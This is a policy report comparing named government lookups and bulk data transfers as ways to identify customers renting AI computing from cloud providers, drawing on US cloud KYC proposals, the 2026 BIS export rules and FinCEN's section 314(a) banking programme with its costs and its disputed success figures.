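# Targeted government lookup requests to cloud providers compared with bulk transfer of customer data

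## The two methods and the present US rules for cloud providers

Named lookup and bulk transfer are two ways for a government to learn from cloud providers who is renting large amounts of computing power. In a named lookup, officials give providers specific subjects to search for in their own records, and the providers report only the matches. In a bulk transfer, providers routinely deliver data on many customers, most of whom are not suspected of anything. Named lookup is modeled on section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, under which the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has sent names to banks since 2002. Nearly all the experience with either method comes from banking, aviation, telecoms and securities. Cloud computing has a stalled draft rule, two recent export rules and some proposals, which show what duties officials and researchers have considered but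 are poor evidence of how well those duties would work.

### What a provider knows about its customers

A cloud provider rents out processing power, storage or networks over the internet, a service known in the trade as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider owns and runs the machines, and the customer decides what software to put on them. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) puts the world market at roughly $180 billion, with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google holding about two-thirds of it. Customers training AI models mostly want time on thousands of specialised chips, wired closely together because they exchange data constantly during training. Few developers can afford to build a data centre for this, so most rent.

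Renting computing power from a cloud provider creates records of who the customer is and how much they use. To open an account, the customer gives a name, an address and a means of payment. Each login comes from an IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. The provider also meters use in chip-hours (one chip for one hour) for billing. Egan and Heim (2023) emphasize the billing record in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A provider that knows the type of chip and the number of hours can estimate how many arithmetic operations a customer has bought, which is the usual measure of the size of a training run, without looking at what the customer did with the chips. They add that providers usually know about very large orders in advance, because chips are scarce, the bill runs to tens of millions of dollars, and the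 buyer normally has to negotiate with a sales team.

What the customer does with the chips is much harder for the provider to see. Contracts promise confidentiality, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Training a new model and running a finished one for users both take a great many chips. Egan and Heim say that the way the customer wants the chips networked gives some indication of which it is doing, but they concede that providers would find a customer's stated purpose hard to verify. Allison and Triolo make a related point about what officials most want to know, such as how a developer trains and tests its model and whether intruders have ever got into its systems. A provider would have to ask the customer for this information and largely take the answer on trust.

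The US government first took an interest in foreign cloud customers because of hacking. In the SolarWinds breach, discovered in 2020, operators linked to Russia got into US government networks partly through cloud services. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identity rules for foreign cloud customers. Export controls later added another reason for concern. From October 2022 Nvidia could no longer sell its most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the chips by the hour. Allison and Triolo add a broader worry that somebody might train one of the most capable AI models for cyberattacks or weapons work without any government knowing.

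### One customer, four ways of asking

Suppose Pellworth, a fictional but unexceptional company with its registered office in Singapore, rents 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips for ninety days in a Malaysian data centre run by an American cloud provider. That is 2,000 × 24 × 90, or 4.32 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the total is about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a large language model. Pellworth told the provider's sales team that it was doing drug discovery, but it is training a model to find security holes in software for its parent company in Shenzhen.

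A named lookup finds Pellworth only if someone already suspects it or its owners. If an intelligence report names the parent, the government sends that name to every large provider, and each one searches its records. Pellworth's provider finds the parent listed as the owner and reports a match. The other providers have nothing to report, so the government learns nothing about their customers. If no agency had heard of the parent, Pellworth would finish its ninety days undisturbed. It would be an unknown threat, meaning a customer who poses a danger but whom no agency has yet identified by name.

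Under bulk transfer, nobody has to suspect a customer before the government receives its data. Each provider sends the government a file, perhaps every month, on all customers above some modest level of use. Pellworth is one line in that file, among universities, film studios and banks. The government then has the information it needs, along with a great deal that it doesn't, but an analyst may never look at Pellworth's line.

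A provider must file a triggered report when a specified event occurs. Banks in the United States, for instance, must report cash transactions above $10,000. For computing power, the event might be a training run over a certain size. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would require the provider to report Pellworth but no smaller customer, while a threshold of 10²⁵ would leave Pellworth unreported. The provider also has to recognise that the job is a training run, and Pellworth has given it a cover story.

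In a search by description, the government sends providers criteria instead of names and asks which customers fit them. A search for customers with a foreign parent, more than 1,000 chips for more than thirty days, and some logins from China would return Pellworth. It would also return companies that are honest about what they do, and someone would then have to distinguish them from those that aren't.

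All of this depends on the provider knowing who Pellworth is. Suppose the account is in the name of a hired director and doesn't mention a parent company. A lookup for the parent then finds nothing, the bulk file contains false particulars, and a criterion about foreign ownership can't be applied. A triggered report is a little more useful, because chip-hours alone can set it off, but officials then learn only that some unidentified party has trained a large model. Incomplete records also harm uninvolved people, because a search on a common name, with no birth date or company number to check it against, produces false matches, which are records that appear to fit but belong to someone else. Whichever method a government prefers, it first needs customer identification, the collecting and checking of each customer's identity. This is usually called know-your-customer, or KYC, and it has taken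 up most of the American effort so far.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, no US rule required cloud providers to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. They proposed applying know-your-customer (KYC) checks, borrowed from banking, above a threshold of total computing operations. They suggested setting the threshold at the level used for GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models at the time. Above it, a provider would establish the customer's legal form, directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), check them against government registries, and ask in general terms what the computing was for. Internal warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold would alert the provider when a customer was getting close.

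Egan and Heim's reporting duty is an early proposal for search by description. The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would report any customer who matched one. Some of the suggested criteria are names, such as those on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of organisations under export restrictions, or on the Treasury's sanctions list. Others describe customers whose boards have significant ties to a country of concern, whose IP addresses originate there, whose funding is unclear, or who ask for far more computing than the current leading models need. Checking a published list is routine, but providers would have to judge which ties are "significant", and two could easily reach different answers about the same company. Egan and Heim offered the profiles as a starting point for consultation, and they expected evasion. A customer could split a large job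 into pieces below the threshold, buy the pieces from several providers, or hide behind a shell company.

The U.S. Department of Commerce published its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* in January 2024. The rule proposed that cloud providers identify their customers and file a report when certain conditions were met. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, presented it as an extension of the know-your-customer (KYC) duties that other industries already had.

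The identification half applied to foreign customers of US providers and of their foreign resellers. Before opening an account, the provider would collect:

- the customer's full name and address, and the places from which it would use the service
- the means and source of payment, including card or account numbers
- an email address and telephone number
- the names of beneficial owners, meaning individuals with substantial control or at least a 25 percent stake.

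The provider would also log the IP addresses used for each login, with dates and times. It would verify the customer's identity from documents or by other means, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. These duties would no longer apply if the customer and all its beneficial owners turned out to be American.

These records would stay with the provider. Each year the department would receive a certification describing the provider's procedures, naming its foreign resellers and giving figures such as the number of customers and the number of foreign accounts still unverified. It would not receive a customer list. One stated purpose of the proposal is "to facilitate law enforcement requests for such records", so this half would have prepared for named lookups without creating any. A provider could win exemption by running an approved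 programme to deter abuse of its services, and might then hold less complete records than its competitors. And because the draft defines a beneficial owner as an individual, the file on Pellworth would name the people behind it but might never mention the Shenzhen company. A lookup for that company could therefore miss Pellworth's file unless the request also named those people.

The triggered report concerned foreign customers training large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. A provider would have 15 days to report after such a transaction occurred or after it had "knowledge" of one, which in the draft's examples includes having reason to believe that one had occurred. Foreign resellers would report to their provider within 15 days, and the provider would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Each report would contain the whole identity record,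 the estimated number of operations, the start and finish dates, the chips used, the customer's precautions against theft of the finished model and any serious breach in the previous four years. The draft left the exact technical conditions to later interpretive rules, so nobody could tell from it how many customers the requirement would cover. Allison and Triolo thought that officials could fairly describe the initial target as a handful of foreign companies. Pellworth might have stayed out of the reports with its story about drug discovery, at least until the provider had reason to doubt it.

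None of this has become law. Allison and Triolo reported in April 2024, on the day the comment period closed, that officials aimed to issue final rules by the end of that year. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, still listed the text as proposed in March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024), an entry in a regulatory tracker, gives the status as "processing consultation" from 29 April 2024 and lists no later step. The draft implemented both Trump's 2021 order and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, but it lost the second of these legal supports when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The proposal looks stalled, and it has not created the general duty to verify customers that Egan and Heim found missing in 2023.

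### The export rules of 2026

The rules that were adopted came through export control. For years BIS had held that renting out computing capacity fell outside its powers. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A company therefore needed a licence to ship an advanced chip to Shanghai, but not to let a customer in Shanghai remotely use the same chip in Malaysia.

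The first change came in January 2026, in a rule that mainly loosened controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of H200-class chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To get that review, an applicant must give BIS a list of any intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places. The applicant must get the list from the buyer of the chips or another party that knows who the users will be. It must also describe to BIS the buyer's KYC procedures for keeping out military users and others barred by US rules.

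This is something like a small bulk transfer, because BIS receives the names of customers nobody suspects before the chips leave the United States. But each licence application is a single event, and the list covers the users the buyer has in mind at that time. The rule sets no timetable for updating it. BIS expected about 100 extra licence applications a year, so it would receive far fewer names this way than from monthly files sent by the large cloud providers. Pellworth would not appear on such a list, because its chips went to Malaysia.

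The second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with Pellworth's situation directly. BIS explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the aim was to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list includes more than 20 countries, among them China.

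"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS rates chips by TPP, which reflects how many operations a chip performs each second and how many bits each operation handles. The chips that the January rule covers all score below 21,000, so a data centre would need at least 572 of them to exceed the threshold. Pellworth's 2,000 chips exceed it if each scores above 6,000, and an H200 scores well above that. Operators cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across several sites, because the total includes "linked" data centres that share resources and balance work between them.

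Whether several customers' computing power counts together is less clear. Wiley Rein describes the test as computing power for "an entity" with the relevant headquarters, while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies" and identifies how aggregation works as an issue for industry to raise in comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027. If all such customers count together, a data centre could cross the threshold with thirty small tenants and would find out only by tracing each one's parent company.

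Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also covers later changes of use, so it applies to an operator that takes on Pellworth a year after installing its chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes text requiring data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct or indirect ownership. This is effectively a customer identification requirement, and it covers the corporate parent that the 2024 draft might have missed.

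Due diligence requires an operator to investigate its customers, but not to report what it finds to the government. The reporting duty that Morrison Foerster lists among the rule's main changes applies only to chip exporters. The rule now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts shipments to companies with US headquarters, and exporters must report the shipments that use this exemption. Otherwise, BIS learns about a customer such as Pellworth only when somebody applies for a licence to serve it. An operator that traces Pellworth to its Shenzhen parent must apply or turn the business away, but one that Pellworth has fooled has no reason to contact BIS, so the government learns nothing new.

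As BIS and the law firms describe them, neither the 2024 draft nor the export rules have the government send providers a name and ask them to search for it. Section 314(a) applies to financial institutions, and US law has no counterpart for cloud providers. Egan and Heim took banking as their model, but their list of banks' duties, which includes identifying customers, tracing beneficial owners and reporting suspicious activity, omits these searches. An investigator can already use ordinary legal process to demand one provider's records on a named customer, but needs some idea which provider to ask. A request to the whole industry would be new, and any estimate of how well it would work is an analogy from banking. The analogy is weakest on identity, because US banks must by law run customer identification programmes, so FinCEN sends names to institutions that have already checked who their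 customers are. Cloud providers today could often compare a name only with what the customer typed in when opening the account.

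## FinCEN's named lookups since 2002: procedure, results and cost

No government or commercial database could tell an American investigator where a suspect banks, according to FinCEN's December 2025 supporting statement, *Requirement for Information Sharing Between Government Agencies and Financial Institutions*, so investigators have to ask the institutions. Section 314(a) allows an investigator to query roughly 13,000 of them at once. FinCEN has handled more than 9,000 such requests, which makes the programme the main evidence on how named lookup works in practice, although most of the figures come from FinCEN itself.

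### From a name to a subpoena

A lookup begins when a law enforcement agency certifies in writing that each person or organisation it names is engaged in terrorism or money laundering, or is reasonably suspected of it on credible evidence. The agency supplies identifiers such as a date of birth, address and social security number, so that an institution can tell people with similar names apart, and it names an official who will answer questions. Section 1010.520 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets these requirements (current text in eCFR's *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions*). The rule does not require a judge's approval.

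In money laundering cases the agency must also certify that the matter is significant and that it could not find the information by traditional means. The significance test exists because money laundering can follow from almost any profitable crime. FinCEN (2013) asked for documents showing the size or impact of the case, the seriousness of the underlying crime and its importance to one of the agency's major programmes. Its examples ranged from arms trafficking to cigarette smuggling.

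At first, only federal agencies could apply. In 2010, FinCEN opened the programme to state and local agencies, certain foreign agencies (in practice, those from the European Union) and itself (FinCEN, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal*, 2025).

FinCEN's staff review every request but rarely reject one. The Treasury Office of Inspector General, in *FinCEN’s 314 Information Sharing Programs Are Useful But Need FinCEN’s Attention* (2017), counted 745 requests in fiscal years 2010 to 2012. FinCEN posted 711 and rejected the other 34 after the requesting agencies failed to answer its questions. So the review mostly checks that an application is complete, and any real restraint has to come from the agency that signs the certificate.

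Every two weeks FinCEN posts the approved names on a secure website and notifies a designated contact at each institution. The contact downloads the list as a file, which many institutions load into their software. Institutions search for accounts the subject holds now or held in the past 12 months, and for transactions in the past six months that were made outside any account, such as a one-off wire transfer. The search covers loans, securities and safe-deposit boxes as well as ordinary deposits. If the software finds an apparent match, an employee checks whether the customer is the person on the list.

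An institution has two weeks to reply, and it replies only if it has a match. It ticks a box beside the subject's name and clicks "submit".

The rule requires an institution that finds a match to report the account number, or the date and type of the transaction, along with identifying details the customer gave. FinCEN has waived this since 2003, so institutions need only confirm the match, which reduces their work and is meant to get answers to investigators sooner. Investigators at five agencies told the Inspector General's auditors that they would like to receive the details again. One official described serving a subpoena for an account and then learning that the match was a single transaction, which required a second subpoena. Officials at two federal bank regulators thought fuller replies would not burden the banks they supervised. FinCEN kept the waiver but agreed to tell institutions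 that they could add the details in a comment box.

The limited reply protects customers in one respect, because a false match reveals very little about them. It also means that a match is only a lead that shows an investigator which bank to approach. To see statements or other documents, the agency needs a subpoena or other legal process, and must meet the standard that applies.

The requesting agency can wait up to two weeks for FinCEN to post a name, and the last replies may take another two weeks. FinCEN used to hold all the replies until the deadline, but since May 2016 it has emailed new matches to the agency each night, so the first ones arrive sooner. Investigators told the auditors that institutions nearly always answered on time, and one investigator had expected to wait much longer.

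### Secrecy and limits on use

The list of names is itself sensitive because it reveals to thousands of companies whom the government suspects. Under the rule on eCFR, an institution may not disclose that FinCEN has requested or obtained information, except to FinCEN, to the requesting agency, or as far as necessary to comply. The institution cannot tell the customer, and the rule does not provide for anyone to tell the customer later.

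The institution may use the names for three purposes: replying to FinCEN, deciding whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction, and meeting its other duties under the anti-money-laundering rules. The rule does not require a bank to close a suspect's account, but the bank may consider the request when deciding whether to do so. Someone whom an agency wrongly suspects could therefore lose an account without learning why.

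Unless a request specifies otherwise, an institution need not watch for the subject's future accounts or transactions, which helps keep the list from becoming a permanent blacklist. Institutions in a separate voluntary scheme, section 314(b), may share information about the person with one another if they don't reveal that FinCEN asked. All institutions receiving requests must protect them, but the security procedures they already apply to customers' personal information are enough. The rule sets no deadline for deleting the names, and two organisations that commented on the programme in 2025 asked FinCEN to set or clarify one.

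The Right to Financial Privacy Act normally restricts what a bank can tell the government about a customer. The rule treats each reply as information that federal law requires the bank to report, which the Act exempts. That exemption covers only financial records, so it would not apply to a cloud provider, whose disclosures come under the Stored Communications Act of 1986.

### The false start of 2002

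The first version of the programme lasted 22 days. BankersOnline's *Status of the USA PATRIOT Act Section 314(a)/Information Requests* gives the starting date as 4 November 2002. FinCEN sent the names by email and fax and asked for replies within seven business days. It made ten transmissions, but only the first completed the process. On 26 November FinCEN and the main federal bank regulators announced a moratorium. The Civic Research Institute's *USA PATRIOT Act Monitor News Release* reports that the moratorium covered new requests and excused institutions from finishing existing ones. It attributes the halt to logistical problems that institutions and their trade associations had raised. A Federal Reserve letter mentioned trouble with the mass distribution of requests but gave no details.

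FinCEN resumed requests on 18 February 2003, the date announced in its *USA PATRIOT Act Section 314* (2003). During the pause, it had consulted the industry and written answers to common questions. It later gave institutions two weeks to reply, and from March 2005 it used a secure website instead of email attachments, though some institutions still received their lists by fax (FinCEN 2005).

Published accounts of the suspension describe practical problems, such as delivery and deadlines, and do not suggest that banks objected in principle to searching for named suspects. A new scheme for cloud providers could have similar problems if officials sent out names before they had a contact at each provider and a secure way to reach them. It would have fewer contacts to set up, but could still have problems in its first month.

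### How use of the programme has grown

Use grew slowly after the restart. By 25 November 2003, ten federal agencies had made 188 requests naming 1,256 subjects, according to FinCEN's *Industry Partnership Results in Valuable Investigative Leads*. FinCEN (2020) reported a running total of 4,906 requests, and nearly as many more have followed in less than six years. ABA Banking Journal, the magazine of the American Bankers Association, reprints FinCEN's running total every few months. The figure for 23 June 2026 comes from its *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026), and the figure for 2 September 2025 from a FinCEN fact sheet (2025).

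| Date | All requests | Terrorism | Money laundering | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | 424 | 155 | 269 | FinCEN |
| February 2013 | 1,854 | 404 | 1,450 | FinCEN |
| December 2020 | 4,906 | 680 | 4,226 | FinCEN |
| January 2024 | 6,542 | 797 | 5,745 | ABA Banking Journal |
| September 2025 | 8,125 | 886 | 7,239 | FinCEN |
| June 2026 | 9,091 | 940 | 8,151 | ABA Banking Journal |

Total requests had reached 9,403 by 15 September 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal. Much of the growth is recent. FinCEN counted 460 requests in fiscal year 2021, 558 in 2023 and 818 in 2024. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 1,065 for 2025, from 114 agencies, up from 63 agencies in 2023. FinCEN attributes the increase to its own training and promotion, and to the switch from paper to electronic applications in mid-2023.

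Terrorism was the subject of 37% of the requests made by August 2005, but only 58 of the 1,065 made in fiscal year 2025, or about 5%. This shift is consistent with the law, which has covered money laundering from the beginning. Still, a power Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 is now used mainly for ordinary criminal investigations, and state and local police can use it too. Anyone designing a similar power for cloud computing should expect pressure to widen it, whatever offences it covers at first.

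The 1,065 requests named 6,883 subjects and brought 64,259 positive replies, an average of just over nine per subject. These totals are small compared with the roughly 26 million suspicious-activity and cash reports that institutions filed in the same year.

Only a minority of the institutions that search send those replies. Requests in fiscal years 2010 to 2012 named over 8,500 subjects and produced at least 50,000 matches, all reported by about 2,400 institutions. More than 22,000 were taking part when the Inspector General's auditors did their work, so roughly nine in ten searched for three years without having anything to report. This protected their customers' privacy, but the institutions still had to do the searches.

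The 64,259 positive replies are also not a count of new discoveries, because an agency may already have known about a matched account. This can happen even though agencies must try other methods first, since a subject may have one known account and several hidden ones. By August 2005, institutions had reported 22,458 matches, including 941 inconclusive ones, while agencies had told FinCEN of 1,777 new accounts and 3,076 new transactions. Part of the gap may exist because some agencies never sent feedback.

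### Did 95% of requests lead to arrests or indictments?

FinCEN stated in its December 2020 fact sheet that 95% of requests "have contributed to arrests or indictments". It advertised this figure for several years and was already using it when the total number of requests was a little over 3,500. Some in the industry doubted the figure even then, as shown by the headline of a report by Pasquali, *As FinCEN Claims Data Exchange Program Success, Industry Remains Skeptical*.

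The percentage comes from a survey of the agencies that made the requests, and it rose steeply. On FinCEN's first feedback form, 47% of requests had contributed to arrests and 54% to indictments. A revised form combined the two outcomes. The combined figure was 55% in an early FinCEN fact sheet and 74% in the February 2013 one, and it later reached 95%. Some increase is natural as cases progress, but the figure would also rise if agencies with successes to report became more likely to return the form.

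The Treasury Office of Inspector General examined 503 requests from October 2009 to December 2011 and found that FinCEN had received feedback on 165 of them, or 33%, by the end of August 2013. If the response rate was the same when FinCEN calculated its 95% figure, the requests known to have helped with an arrest or indictment would be about 31% of all requests. The true share could be anywhere from 31% to 98%, depending on the outcomes of the unreported cases. The 2020 fact sheet describes its figures as averages from feedback received, but gives no response rate.

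The auditors also criticised the survey's wording. FinCEN asked agencies whether newly discovered accounts or transactions had helped to obtain a complaint, indictment or arrest, and "If yes, how many?" An agency could answer with the number of accounts or the number of arrests. FinCEN told the auditors that it recorded whatever number it received, and they concluded that the answers could not be considered reliable. FinCEN also sent the form 12 to 18 months after a request, when many investigations were still years from finishing. This would tend to understate the programme's results, so the survey's faults do not all bias the results in the same direction. FinCEN said it clarified the questions in September 2016 and now waits at least 18 months before sending the form.

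Clearer wording would still not show how much the lookups "contributed" to arrests and indictments. An agency using section 314(a) must already have credible evidence against its subject, so many of the people arrested would probably have been arrested without a lookup. One agency told the auditors that it could not easily attribute indictments to the lookups, because cases usually draw on several sources of information. To measure the programme's effect, FinCEN would have to compare similar investigations with and without a lookup, and none of its fact sheets includes such a comparison.

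The raw counts from the early years are more modest. By August 2005 the 424 requests had produced 1,054 grand jury subpoenas, 77 arrests, 72 indictments and 10 convictions. Even if every arrest and indictment came from a different request, they would account for only 35% of requests. The cases were still recent and feedback was presumably incomplete then too, so neither this 35% nor the 95% figure can be treated as a success rate. The subpoena count is the most informative of these figures because it shows that investigators acted on what they received.

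The September 2025 fact sheet omits the 95% figure and the whole section on feedback, without giving a reason. FinCEN now cites successful prosecutions instead. Each year it invites law enforcement agencies to nominate prosecutions that made good use of financial reports, and it says that 14 of the 37 cases nominated for fiscal year 2025 had used section 314(a). These cases were chosen because financial information helped, but they do show that a lookup can contribute to a successful prosecution. So do the auditors' interviews, in which all six of the agencies that used section 314(a) most called the information very helpful. It is not known how often an investigation would have failed without that information.

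In all these successes, lookups located money belonging to people already under investigation. For computing, this evidence would support using lookups to find where a known company rents its chips, but not to discover an unknown threat such as Pellworth.

### Who pays for the searches

FinCEN must periodically estimate how much paperwork the programme creates. The December 2025 statement assumes 116 requests a year, with an average of five subjects each, sent to 12,726 institutions:

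116 × 5 × 12,726 = 7,381,080 searches a year

A search here means one institution looking for one name, whether or not it finds anything. FinCEN assumes that each search takes four minutes and costs ten cents for technology and data security, that each institution spends five hours a year on administration, and that labor costs $120.07 an hour. The total is 555,702 hours and $67.5 million, or about $9 per search. Because every name goes to every participating institution, searching for one subject costs the industry about $116,000.

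The government spends about $1.1 million a year on labour for the programme. An agency that adds a name to its request pays almost none of the resulting cost, so it has little financial reason to keep its list short. That leaves the certificate and FinCEN's review to limit the number of names.

The estimate of 116 requests a year excludes requests made for federal law enforcement agencies, which are most of the total. According to the footnotes of the September 2025 notice, the Paperwork Reduction Act, which obliges FinCEN to publish the estimate, does not apply to those requests. Nearly all of the 116 come from state and local police. FinCEN's running total of all requests rose from 6,542 on 9 January 2024 to 8,125 on 2 September 2025. This increase of 1,583 in under 20 months amounts to about 960 requests a year, eight times the estimate.

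FinCEN gives the missing figures in the same footnotes. In 2024 it handled 782 requests for federal investigations and 122 others. The federal requests led to about 78.6 million searches, which took institutions 5.2 million hours and cost them $637 million. Adding the official estimate of $67.5 million brings the total to roughly $700 million a year, more than ten times that estimate and about 640 times what the government spends. The federal searches produced about 58,700 confirmed matches, one for every 1,340 searches, at a cost of nearly $11,000 per match.

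All the dollar figures depend on FinCEN's estimate that an institution spends four minutes searching for each subject. FinCEN proposed that figure in 2022, raised it to 32 minutes after institutions commented, and returned to four in 2025. It now reasons that most institutions use well-established and often automated searches, and that most searches end quickly with no match or an obvious one. As a result, the official burden estimate fell by 81% between 2022 and 2025, from 2.9 million hours to 555,702, while the number of searches rose by about a third. At 32 minutes each, the federal searches of 2024 alone would have cost about $5 billion.

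Four minutes seems much the more plausible average, since software can check a whole list in one run. FinCEN says that most subjects take far less, but it has not timed the searches. In its 2025 notice, it assumes about three minutes for a straightforward search and about two hours for a difficult one, and asks institutions how long the work takes. FinCEN weighted the two figures by the share of searches that ended in a positive reply. This leaves out false matches, where an employee might spend an hour establishing that a customer only shares the subject's name and then report nothing. If such cases are common, the average is too low.

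Six of the eight organisations that commented on FinCEN's notice asked for more identifiers in each request, to reduce false matches. One proposed that agencies supply the same details about a suspect that banks must collect from a new customer, so that both sides would have the same fields to compare. Another commenter thought that FinCEN's estimate ignored how frequent false matches were. FinCEN replied that it had received too little information to judge, and did not change its figures. Auditors also heard that some of the replies agencies received were false matches, in which the name matched but the social security number did not.

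Small institutions reported very different burdens. One commenter called the process manageable for a small community bank. Another, from a small credit union, complained that the necessary software was expensive and still left some checking to be done by hand. A third said credit union staff might spend one to two days on a request. FinCEN considered such comments broadly consistent with its estimate of four minutes per subject, because a request contains several subjects. At that rate, however, five subjects would take only 20 minutes. The third commenter may have meant the whole fortnightly list, which would contain about 265 names on the fiscal year 2025 figures and take nearly 18 hours, or about two working days.

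An average institution faces about 450 hours of work a year once federal requests are included, or more than eleven working weeks. FinCEN accepts that institutions that search manually may need longer per name than the average. Two commenters wanted separate estimates by institution size, but FinCEN has not revised its analysis.

A cloud scheme would cost less than $116,000 per subject. FinCEN's figure is that high because FinCEN sends each name to almost 13,000 institutions, the great majority of which have never dealt with the person. The cloud market is so concentrated that a handful of searches could cover most of it. The $9 cost per search is a less reliable estimate for cloud providers, because it depends on banks usually being able to settle a doubtful match with a birth date or taxpayer number they already hold. A cloud provider often could not do this.

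## Banks' routine reports: volume, use and cost

American banks and other financial businesses send FinCEN about 26 million reports a year that no investigator has asked for. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN received 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which record cash transactions of more than $10,000 by one customer in one day. It also received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, which a bank files when its staff think a transaction may involve a crime. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its later amendments require both kinds of report. A government that wanted regular data on cloud customers might well build a similar system, and the American figures give some idea of how much data it would receive and how much of it anyone would read.

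### A fixed sum and a judgement

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports in 1972 and has never changed it. If a customer's cash transactions in one business day total more than that, the bank sends FinCEN the name, address, Social Security number and occupation of the person involved, along with details of the transactions. Each report has a trigger, but the trigger is so common, and so loosely connected with crime, that the result is close to bulk transfer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined ten years of these reports in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Where a report gave the customer's line of business, it was most often a grocery or convenience store, a restaurant or bar, or a gas station. Banks may exempt some customers, but large banks told GAO that exempting one took more time and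 carried more legal risk than filing the reports.

Inflation has made currency reporting more like bulk transfer. GAO calculated that the original $10,000 threshold, adjusted for inflation, would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and that an adjusted threshold would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014. Reports multiplied tenfold because prices rose while the threshold stayed fixed, without any official deciding on the increase. A cloud threshold fixed in chip-hours or operations could also cover more customers over time, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary customers buy more of it.

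The suspicious activity report came later, after Congress authorised it in 1992. According to GAO, a bank must generally file one if it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. The bank's own judgement triggers the report, so the government receives a reason for suspicion along with the name. Banks have an incentive to file when in doubt, because a missed report can bring a penalty while an unnecessary one takes only staff time.

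The currency report requirement also leads to suspicious activity reports. A customer with $27,000 in criminal cash can avoid a currency report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. Splitting deposits like this is called structuring, and banks must report it as suspicious. Filers recorded structuring more than 900,000 times in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Investigators told GAO that the cash threshold is useful partly because it drives criminals into behaviour that banks can notice.

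### What the reports cost

Since fiscal year 2022, currency reports have grown slowly from 20.6 million, and suspicious activity reports have grown somewhat faster from 4.3 million. The consultancy Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), also citing FinCEN, gives just over 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for calendar year 2025, including 2.19 million from banks, savings associations and credit unions. This is 700,000 below the total for fiscal year 2025. The three-month difference between the two years can't explain the gap, so the totals presumably count different things.

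FinCEN estimates that filing a currency report takes eight minutes on average, or about 24 minutes for nonbank businesses without an automated system. The form still lists 40 minutes, which the government has described in court as outdated. At eight minutes each, the 21.5 million reports filed in 2025 would have taken nearly 2.9 million hours. At the $120.07 an hour that FinCEN assumes for its named lookups, they would have cost about $344 million, or $16 each.

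The $344 million is roughly half of the $700 million that section 314(a) searches cost on FinCEN's assumptions, which is surprising because routine reporting collects so much more. But $344 million is too low for the whole system. It leaves out suspicious activity reports, which take longer because somebody has to investigate and write an account of what happened. It may also miss much of the work that comes before filing. Some banks told GAO that they record who is at the counter for every cash transaction, or for any above $500, because small transactions can add up to $10,000 by the end of the day. Most of those records never go into a report.

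Congress ordered the Treasury to review the $10,000 reporting threshold by January 2022, but the Treasury had not reported by July 2024. In December 2024, GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports and drop fields that investigators rarely use. FinCEN agreed, but the threshold was still in place in September 2026. FinCEN has been more willing to delay or drop new requirements than to cut existing ones. At the end of 2025, it published a rule delaying suspicious activity reporting by investment advisers. In November 2026, it withdrew a six-year-old plan to lower the threshold at which businesses must collect and pass on identifying details for cross-border payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

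Doubling both reporting thresholds would have cut currency reports by 65% in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21%. The argument for leaving the cash threshold alone comes from IRS-CI, the tax service's criminal investigators. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), in about 70% of investigations that began solely with a currency report, the main subject had at least one report for less than $20,000 that combined several transactions. Some of these people probably had larger reports too, so a $20,000 threshold would not necessarily have lost all those cases.

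### How many reports anyone opens

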